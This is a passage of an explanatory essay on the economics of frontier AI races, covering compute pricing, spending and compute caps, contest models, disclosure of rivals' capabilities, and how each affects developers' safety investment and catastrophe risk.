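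A firm that doubles its budget alone always ends up with half of the chips. But the more supply responds to price, the less its rivals lose, and if every firm raises its budget, everyone's work speeds up instead of the money just enriching suppliers. Supply can also grow for reasons unrelated to the current price. If factories tripled their output to 9 million chips and the firms kept their original budgets, the price would fall to $10,000 and each firm would get 3 million.

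The market through most of 2026 was somewhere between the first two rows. Capacity was growing, but between January and October rental prices rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 chip and 120 percent for its B200, according to Asianet Newsable. Dwarkesh cites a report that Google was paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips. That is about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the open-market price. He takes the difference as a sign of how much more developers pay for capacity that is secure and large enough for their work. Ko reports in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"* that an executive at the cloud company Nebius said in October he expected all data center capacity due in 2027 to sell out. Nebius rents out such capacity, so it had an interest in predicting strong demand.

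The market turned within weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus at the end of November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* cites an AI company executive who said the price of some multiyear contracts had dropped by 30 to 40 percent. At one event for trading such contracts, 59 percent of the participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. It is unclear how widespread the fall was, because most contracts are private. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則* cites companies that track rental prices and found them fairly stable, which suggests that some buyers simply had chips that others needed.

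The new US rule was one cause of the surplus. Operators that had bought chips to serve Chinese customers tried to sell the capacity to American ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell by 7 percent in a few weeks. A compute cap that covered only some developers could similarly lower chip prices for everyone else by freeing up the chips those developers gave up.

### A spending cap and a compute cap

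Suppose a regulator limits each of the three firms to $15 billion of spending on chips. If suppliers still sell 3 million chips, the price drops to $15,000 and each firm gets the same 1 million chips as before. The cap saves the firms $45 billion at the suppliers' expense without slowing anyone's research, at least until the lower price leads suppliers to make fewer chips.

Capping each firm at 500,000 chips would halve the firms' computing power and leave 1.5 million chips for other buyers. If the price had to fall to $15,000 to attract those buyers, each firm would spend $7.5 billion on chips instead of $30 billion. It could spend the other $22.5 billion on hiring researchers, buying data and developing methods that get more capability from each chip. This would weaken the cap to the extent that better methods can make up for missing chips. A cap on total spending, including salaries and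 data, would not leave this money free, although a developer could still choose how to divide its allowance.

Spending caps favor developers with cheap hardware. Under a $10 billion cap, a developer that pays $40,000 per chip can buy 250,000, while one that makes an equally good chip for $20,000 can have 500,000. The advantage goes to companies large enough to design their own chips or negotiate a discount, and every developer has a reason to look for cheaper hardware.

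Many computing deals don't have a clear price. Cloud companies regularly charge different customers different prices, according to Jensen and colleagues, who give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. Suppose a cloud company gives a developer $2 billion of computing credit in exchange for shares. The developer has spent no cash, and the $2 billion may be the list price of computing that the cloud company would normally sell for half as much. A regulator would have to decide what the credit was worth. When a developer belongs to the company that supplies its chips, as Google DeepMind does, the price depends on that company's internal accounting.

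A compute cap avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on price, but the regulator still has to choose a unit. A cap on the number of chips would push developers to buy the fastest ones. Counting operations corrects for speed, though some operations are more demanding than others. Sastry and colleagues prefer to count all operations, not just floating-point ones, because AI training increasingly uses simpler, less precise number formats. A regulator could also cap both spending and compute, as Formula One limits both a team's spending and its testing.

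### Would more expensive compute make AI safer?

A tax on compute could raise its price but wouldn't limit how much developers could use. In the three-firm example, it wouldn't change anything for the developers, because 3 million chips would be for sale whatever the price. Developers would still pay $30,000 per chip, and a $10,000 tax would leave suppliers with $20,000. A tax reduces developers' compute only if suppliers respond by making fewer chips or selling them to buyers who don't pay the tax.

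Where policy can raise the price that developers pay, the effect on safety could go either way. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Write x for the compute it uses for performance and y for the compute it uses for safety:

performance: p = B × x^β

safety: s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. The exponent θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If buyers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars,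 θ could be close to zero or negative.

Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. An s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers that each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one are both safe 64 percent of the time. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance, as in a Tullock contest. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer an amount d:

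expected gain = (chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r × (x + y)

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer. They start with a guess at what each developer will do, calculate each one's best reply to the others, and repeat until the choices stop changing. No developer can then do better by changing its plans alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium.

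When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α ÷ β

To see where this comes from, substitute the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × y^α ÷ x^(θβ)

If a developer multiplies the compute it uses for safety and for capability by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, cutting both uses raises safety if θ is above 1 and lowers it if θ is below 1. If θ is 2 and the developer halves both uses, safety rises by 41 percent. Odds of avoiding a disaster that were 4 to 1 become 5.7 to 1, which raises the chance of avoiding it from 80 to 85 percent. The developer does less safety work, but its system is easier to control because it is much less capable. If θ is 0.5, the same cut lowers the odds to 3.4 to 1 and the chance to 77 percent, because the lost safety work matters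 more than the lower capability. In equilibrium, developers may also change how they divide their compute, but the computer solutions give the same condition. The paper's introduction states the condition in a way that doesn't match this formula, but the derivation and the plotted results both support the formula.

Jensen and colleagues don't model caps, but their equations suggest that a total cap that cut identical developers' compute equally would improve safety under the same condition. A chip costs the same whether a developer uses it for safety or for performance, so the price affects how much compute the developer buys without directly favoring either use. A share cap restricts only performance work, so it makes the developer's system safer even when a total cap would not, as long as θ is positive and the developer doesn't cut its safety work.

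The model doesn't estimate θ, so it can't be used to find the answer for real AI systems. Jensen and colleagues cite early experiments in which some measures of safety improved steadily with compute, but those results don't show how hard it will be to make much more capable systems safe.

#### Who should get cheaper compute?

A government or cloud company could also change the price of compute for only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired, provided that a disaster would harm the developers at least somewhat. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can't realistically compete, and it can then use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because it lets the developer put more compute into performance while it still faces competition. The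 result also assumes that developers want better performance only to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might keep hurrying even without a rival.

If supply were fixed, such a subsidy would also take chips away from the other developers. Halving the price for one of the three firms would have the same effect as doubling its budget, leaving it with 1.5 million chips and its rivals with 750,000 each.

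Jensen and colleagues ask who should receive a moderate subsidy if one developer gets more performance from the same compute. In their example, the stronger developer is twice as productive, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is high, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it to cut safety. At the highest values of θ in the example, though, giving no subsidy is safest. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better, because both are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

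Helping the more cautious developer can backfire. Suppose one developer believes safety is difficult and its rival believes it is easy. If their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious one is safer. If their beliefs differ only moderately, or if any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the rival may be better. The same can happen when the cautious developer is cautious because it expects a disaster to be worse. A reckless developer that falls behind tends to cut safety to catch up, while a cautious one cuts less, so putting the reckless one ahead can reduce the total danger.

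Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of values and describe them as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The model also simplifies the real industry by assuming that developers can't enter or leave the race, that they buy only compute, and that each makes its choice once with full knowledge of the others' position.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He expects that conditional discounts, such as cheaper compute for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better.

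## When does a cap calm a race, and when does it sharpen it?

In a race between equals, a cap on compute can help every developer. Suppose three equal developers compete for a prize of 90 in a Tullock contest. Without a cap, each spends 20 and expects to gain 10. With a cap of 10 each, all three spend the full 10, because one more unit would still add about 2 to a developer's expected prize and cost only 1. Each still has a one-in-three chance of winning. Together they save 30, and each one's expected gain doubles to 20.

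Real rivals are rarely equal, and a cap that holds back the leader can encourage a laggard that had almost given up.

### When the highest spender wins

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists competing for a political favor, such as a government contract. Both lose whatever they spend, and the one who spends more is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction. It differs from a Tullock contest, in which the smaller spender still has a chance.

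Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the laggard. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other could then adjust its own spending to take advantage. Both therefore vary their spending unpredictably. The leader is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50, which averages 25. The laggard spends nothing half of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, so it averages 12.5. Che and Gale's formula gives the same total, with H for the higher valuation and L for the lower:

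expected total = (L ÷ 2) × (1 + L ÷ H) = 25 × 1.5 = 37.5

The laggard wins only a quarter of the time.

Now suppose a rule caps both at 20. The leader can no longer outspend a laggard that spends the full 20. If both spend 20, they tie and each wins half of the time. The laggard then expects to gain 25 − 20 = 5, which is better than staying out, and the leader expects 50 − 20 = 30. Either would certainly lose by spending less, so both always spend 20. Total spending rises from 37.5 to 40, the laggard's chance of winning doubles to 50 percent, and the leader's expected gain falls from 50 to 30.

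A cap raises total spending only if it falls in a middle range. In the example, a cap above 50 changes nothing, and one between 25 and 50 doesn't change the expected total or the odds. A cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending, to just under 50 at most, and a cap below 18.75 lowers it.

A cap can also draw in a competitor that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a third developer values the prize at 45. Without a cap, only the two developers with the highest valuations spend anything. With a cap of 14, the third can spend 14 for a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth 15 to it. All three then spend 14, for a total of 42.

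Che and Gale extend the argument to research and development, writing that limits on individual spending "could increase total expenditures, and shorten the expected time to innovation." Whether that would make AI more dangerous depends on which developers create the danger. With valuations of 100 and 50, the cap of 20 raises total spending but lowers the larger of the two amounts from an average of about 29 to 20. If only the most advanced developer creates danger, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the cap makes the race safer by slowing the front-runner. If any developer can cause a disaster, as in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, the laggard adds danger of its own when its average spending rises from 12.5 to 20.

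### Luck, loopholes and the number of rivals

Che and Gale's result depends on the highest spender always winning. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that it doesn't arise in Tullock lottery contests. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for contests with several players in which a higher bid improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. Total effort in such contests is greatest without a cap.

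The table compares the two kinds of contest, again with valuations of 100 and 50.

| Cap on each | Total spending if the highest spender wins | Laggard's chance | Total spending in a Tullock contest | Laggard's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 25% | 33.3 | 33% |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 33.3 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 31.6 | 37% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |

In the Tullock contest, a cap of 20 cuts the leader's spending from 22.2 to 20. The laggard raises its spending in response, but only from 11.1 to 11.6, so total spending falls.

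The AI market of 2026 looks more like the Tullock contest because several developers still share it. A race would be closer to an all-pay auction if the first developer to automate AI research could stay ahead permanently.

The outcome also depends on the rule for breaking ties. Che and Gale assume that each rival wins half of the ties, but *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) shows that other rules lead to different behavior. Two developers with equal compute may still differ in data, methods and customers. If the leader won three quarters of the ties, the laggard would spend 20 for a chance worth 12.5, so it would no longer match the leader every time.

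Real caps often have loopholes. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, cite the 1999 Israeli election, after which the winning candidate's party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance law. In their model, rivals can exceed a cap by risking a penalty or using a less efficient method, and each faces the same extra cost. The cap then reduces the capped activity but doesn't change the odds of winning or the total costs, including penalties and workarounds. A compute cap with such loopholes would slow development without saving developers any money.

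Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, point out that a cap may raise one side's costs more than the other's. If the leader relies more on whatever the rule limits, the cap narrows the gap between the rivals and can raise their total costs even when they have ways around it. This could happen with compute, since a developer with unusually many chips would have to make up for the cap with better methods or more researchers, while a smaller rival below the limit carried on as before. Setting a different cap for each developer could also backfire. *Allocation Games with Caps* finds that unequal caps in all-pay auctions can significantly increase the players' efforts.

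A cap is most likely to backfire when there are few rivals. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows that in a contest with many players and prizes, a strict cap always lowers total effort if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last. Everyone in a large contest faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap can't suddenly bring one discouraged player back into the race. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers, so this result offers little reassurance.

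Even in a large contest, a cap can increase total effort if each extra unit of effort takes more resources than the one before. Suppose that progress grows with the square root of compute. One developer that uses 100 units of compute makes 10 units of progress, while two that use 49 each make 7 each, for a total of 14. A cap that moves compute from the largest developers to smaller ones could therefore produce more total progress from slightly less compute. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* finds a similar effect when competitors have private information and there are enough of them. *Bid caps in large contests* finds that a strict cap in a large contest still reduces competitors' total spending.

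A regulator may not know in advance how much each developer values winning. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular case but always reduces average spending across the cases a government might face.

### What each kind of cap does to safety work

The lobbying models have only one kind of effort, so they can't show how a cap would change the way a developer divides its compute. The argument below is based on incentives instead. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 500,000 for capabilities research, 50,000 for safety research and 450,000 to serve customers.

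A total cap of 500,000 chips halves the number the developer can divide among the three uses. If the developer keeps the same proportions, its safety research falls to 25,000 chips. It can still move faster by shifting chips from safety to capabilities, so it is still tempted to cut safety.

A cap on chips may increase the pressure to rush if it lets a smaller rival catch up, because a month's delay reduces a developer's chance of winning much more in a close race than when it is far ahead. Once both developers have reached the cap, they can still compete by shortening their tests.

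Under a share cap of 20 percent, the developer can use only 200,000 chips for capabilities research, which frees 300,000. Those chips can no longer speed up that research directly, so using them for safety costs only the revenue they would have earned. That revenue may still be large. At the B300's rental price in late November 2026, 100,000 chips would earn about $6.3 billion a year, if the market could absorb that many.

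A share cap doesn't require the developer to do more safety research, and the developer could use all 300,000 chips to serve customers. Their payments could then buy more chips, a fifth of which could go to capabilities research, so serving customers would still speed up that research somewhat, but later and less directly. The developer would also have a reason to label capabilities research as safety research.

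A run cap changes the choice between speed and safety the least. The developer can't train a larger model, but it can use spare chips for experiments on better methods, so moving those chips to safety would still slow it down.

Under all three caps, a developer that holds back a finished model for testing still gives its rivals time to catch up, but they gain less in that time if the cap slows them too. If they advance at half their former speed, they make only as much progress during a month of testing as they used to make in two weeks.

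### How much would a common limit on research slow the race?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a numerical model of a share cap that binds every developer. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for capabilities research only doubles the pace of progress. AI also speeds up its own development, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

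Capable models create danger every month they are in use, and training stronger ones creates more. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of this research at the starting rate cuts the danger from later models by almost two thirds. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use longer.

Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into capabilities research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. A catastrophe caused by any developer would destroy what all of them stand to gain. The developers stop speeding up where the value of another month's delay equals a hurdle:

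V = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| V | How much one more month of delay reduces the total danger | Depends on the speed chosen |
| N | The number of developers | 3 |
| r | The gain from receiving profits a month sooner | 0.25% |
| k | How strongly each month of lead improves the odds of winning | 0.075 |
| p | The prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain | 0.5 |

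At this value of k, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The developers share the half of the gains outside the prize equally, whoever wins. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

Suppose one developer finishes a month early. Getting its profits sooner raises its expected gain by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds another 2.5 percent. Each month of delay therefore lowers its expected gain by 2.75 percent. But a developer that delays alone reduces only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total. For the delay to be worthwhile, a month must reduce that danger by three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent.

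A common rule delays all three developers together, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and it reduces the danger at all three. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

The percentages here refer to cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Reducing it by 0.083, the value of a month when the developers are racing, would lower that probability to about 73 percent.

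| Situation | Share of compute for capabilities research | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

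The common rule in the table is the one that would maximize the developers' joint gains. At 0.06 percent, it almost stops capabilities research at first. Progress resumes because computing power keeps doubling, and by month 69 the developers have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with.

Policymakers are more likely to consider limiting capabilities research to 5 or 10 percent of compute. Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 28 months under a 10 percent cap, the figure Lifland uses as an example, and 33 months under a 5 percent cap, the limit implied by AI Futures Project's suggested minimums for customers and safety. Even if safety research stayed at 5 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would be 52 percent under the 10 percent cap and 40 percent under the 5 percent cap. A cap has to be deep to make much difference, because halving capabilities research from 50 to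 25 percent of compute would lengthen the takeoff by only about four months.

Gan also estimates how much of the racing comes from the prize for being first and how much from each developer counting only part of the harm it causes. If arriving first no longer improved a developer's chance of winning, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already counted all the harm they cause, removing the prize would close only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other, and the prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

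#### What if only one developer slows down?

One developer's restraint achieves much less than the same limit on everyone:

| Limit on capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe if it binds all three | Probability if it binds only one | Share the other two choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% | 44% |
| 0.06% | 6% | 57% | 35% |

A developer that restrains itself alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction in danger that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat rather than speeding up to exploit its restraint. But if the prize were small compared with what developers gain regardless of who wins, modest restraint by one would lead the others to speed up.

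#### Requiring more safety research

Gan tests a rule that makes developers devote more compute to safety but lets them choose how much to use for capabilities research. When 10 percent of compute goes to safety, racing developers raise the share going to capabilities research from 50 to 58.9 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. When 25 percent goes to safety, they put the remaining 75 percent into capabilities research, and the probability falls to 53.6 percent. If the developers also had a common rule on capabilities research, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

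Racing developers speed up because greater safety leaves less danger for a delay to remove. The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. If it were 25 percent more productive, the danger at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Developers would then raise capabilities research to 61 percent of compute, bringing the danger back up to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back. In their model, a firm that pauses can resume safely once safety knowledge has caught up, so faster progress shortens the pause.

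In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. The paper models a single developer and represents its rivals as a limit on delay. In the model, taking the compute from customers and using more of it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. Early safety research helps most because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that comes later. Cutting capabilities research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

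That result assumes that customers can use the chips released from research when the takeoff ends. Cutting research delays that moment, so under this assumption customers lose a great deal by waiting. If they could use only part of the released compute, cutting research would become the way to gain safety with the smaller loss. The same would be true for a developer that already put more than about 64 percent of its compute into capabilities research. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that was necessarily capabilities research.

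Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they move. In Gan's model of competing developers, such an agreement can reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but developers still gain as much as before from moving faster.

#### Publishing research instead of capping it

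In the same model, the race would also stop if every developer immediately published all its findings about capabilities. They would then share a single frontier, and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would raise the danger from that shared frontier, so each would weigh the full increase in danger against the benefit of finishing sooner. They would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

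In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work private, which restores the advantage of moving first. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing findings differs from disclosing compute, because knowing how many chips a rival uses doesn't reveal how to build its AI system.

### How reliable are these numbers?

The 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are judgments from a worked example by AI Futures Project, not figures Gan derived from data. The model also assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capabilities research, and k is chosen to produce that result, so the 50 percent isn't evidence that competition drives real developers to devote that much compute to it.

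The danger of a race depends heavily on how much a lead improves the odds of winning. If a lead mattered half as much, racing developers would put 8 percent of their compute into capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, and the probability would be 81 percent. A common rule is much safer than a race in all the reported cases, though how much safer varies.

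If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The hurdle for a month's delay when developers race is then 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle, down from 33 times, and the prize explains an average of 44 percent of the gap. If the starting probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of k produces the assumed 50 percent, because the wish to profit sooner already pushes developers past that level. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff. No value of k works for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months either, and some forecasts Gan cites have a median of only 9 months.

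The effect of a cap also depends on whether safety knowledge improves with time. In the model, half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, so waiting helps even when safety budgets stay the same. If knowledge didn't improve, delay would only prolong the danger, and there would be no reason to slow anyone down, even under a common rule.

The model leaves out customer revenue, so racing developers can end up with no compute for customers, which a real company could hardly afford. Customer revenue might slow the race by keeping chips out of research, or intensify it by rewarding whoever has the best AI model. The model also assumes that computing power keeps doubling under the common rule, but developers that could use almost none of their chips for capabilities research might buy far fewer. On the other hand, Gan counts only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe, so a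 government that counted everyone's losses would have reason to accept more delay.

The paper is a preprint from November 2026. Gan directed Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and can't respond if a rival speeds up or slows down. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, but in the basic version each can always see exactly how far the other has got, something real developers can't do.

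## Does knowing rivals' compute calm the race or feed it?

The case for disclosure assumes that developers would hurry less if they could see how far their rivals had got. Economic models support both this view and its opposite. If each developer chooses only once between speed and safety, learning that a rival is close behind can push it to cut safety. But if developers can respond to each other over months or years, being able to tell quickly when a rival has sped up makes it easier for both to go slowly.

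### Why more information can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

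A team that wins without causing a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore lets the leader win as long as

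(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which gives s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the laggard from overtaking. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if the lead is 0.5 and 90 percent if it is 0.1.

A team that knows only its own capability can't react to the gap between itself and its rival. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c ÷ (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. Disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When the teams know each other's capability, a small gap is enough to make them take risks, even if both are strong.

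For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their rivals' capability nor their own. Each then expects an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose from a disaster than a team that knows it is weak. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

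Developers today know much more about their own position than about their rivals', so they would mainly learn about their rivals from a disclosure rule. In most rows of the table, that raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. But with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, it lowers the danger from 56 to 42 percent. A laggard that only mildly dislikes its rival is often content to let the rival win if it knows it is behind, but may gamble if it doesn't know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

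### How much depends on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave some of the outcome to luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Performance is again capability minus safety, but a lead in performance only improves a state's odds:

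chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two equal states take full precautions, and one then gives up half of its precautions. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent. If m is 6, it rises to 95 percent. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. Close rivals become more careful as luck matters more, because cutting safety then improves their odds less. At a tie, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points when luck matters little (m = 6), but by only 0.25 points when it matters more (m = 1). When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from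 weak states that gamble without knowing how strong their rival is, and their behavior is less sensitive to m. Public information is therefore safer in races where luck matters a lot, but secrecy can be safer in decisive races between bitter rivals.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, secrecy becomes the safer option once m passes 6. But this example is a weak argument for secrecy, because at the extreme where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a danger of about 49 percent for these values whether or not capabilities are public. Secrecy helps much more when capabilities vary widely and enmity is at its highest, as in the third row of the table, where it halves the danger.

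The two papers share most of their assumptions and differ mainly over how much luck affects who wins. Whether knowing rivals' compute would calm an AI race depends on whether a small lead would settle it, and that could change as the race goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a change during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast quite accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one first. If AI follows the same course, a disclosure rule that reduces the danger early in the race could increase it near the end.

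#### What happened in earlier races

Secrecy made the race for the atomic bomb worse in one respect. The United States hurried partly because it didn't know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

False information had a similar effect in the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would become discouraged and give way. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet figures might have prevented the buildup.

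Accurate information set off the space race. The US government had given its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch revealed that the two countries were closer in capability than the Americans had thought, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build more of their own.

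These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because the countries differed in far more than what they knew about each other. The missile case shows why auditing matters, since a developer that exaggerated its computing power to discourage rivals could frighten them into buying more.

### Rivals that can respond

The states and teams in these models choose their level of safety once and can't make a deal. Knowing about rivals can be more useful when a deal is possible. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with an agreement to share profits. Firms in the extended model often have more reason to join the agreement when they know each other's capabilities.

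Leading developers have said they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. For companies to slow down together, each would need to find out fairly soon if another had broken its word.

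In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how soon a firm notices its rival speeding up. As in the original, two firms risk a disaster if they get ahead of safety knowledge, but now each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed lag L before release. A firm can therefore speed up for that long before its rival notices.

Take the firms from the earlier example, whose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced and by 10 percent if both kept to the speed of safety knowledge. The model needs a few more numbers:

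| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | How heavily firms discount profits a year away | 0.3 |
| α | Growth in a firm's profits from a year of its own full-speed progress | 0.5 |
| β | Loss of profits from a year of its rival's full-speed progress | 0.3 |
| g | Speed of safety knowledge, as a fraction of full speed | 0.5 |
| λ | Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety knowledge | 0.15 |

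If both firms pace forever, profits grow by g × (α − β) = 0.1 a year and there is no danger. Each firm's future profits are then worth

P = 1 ÷ (r − 0.1) = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

times its current yearly profit.

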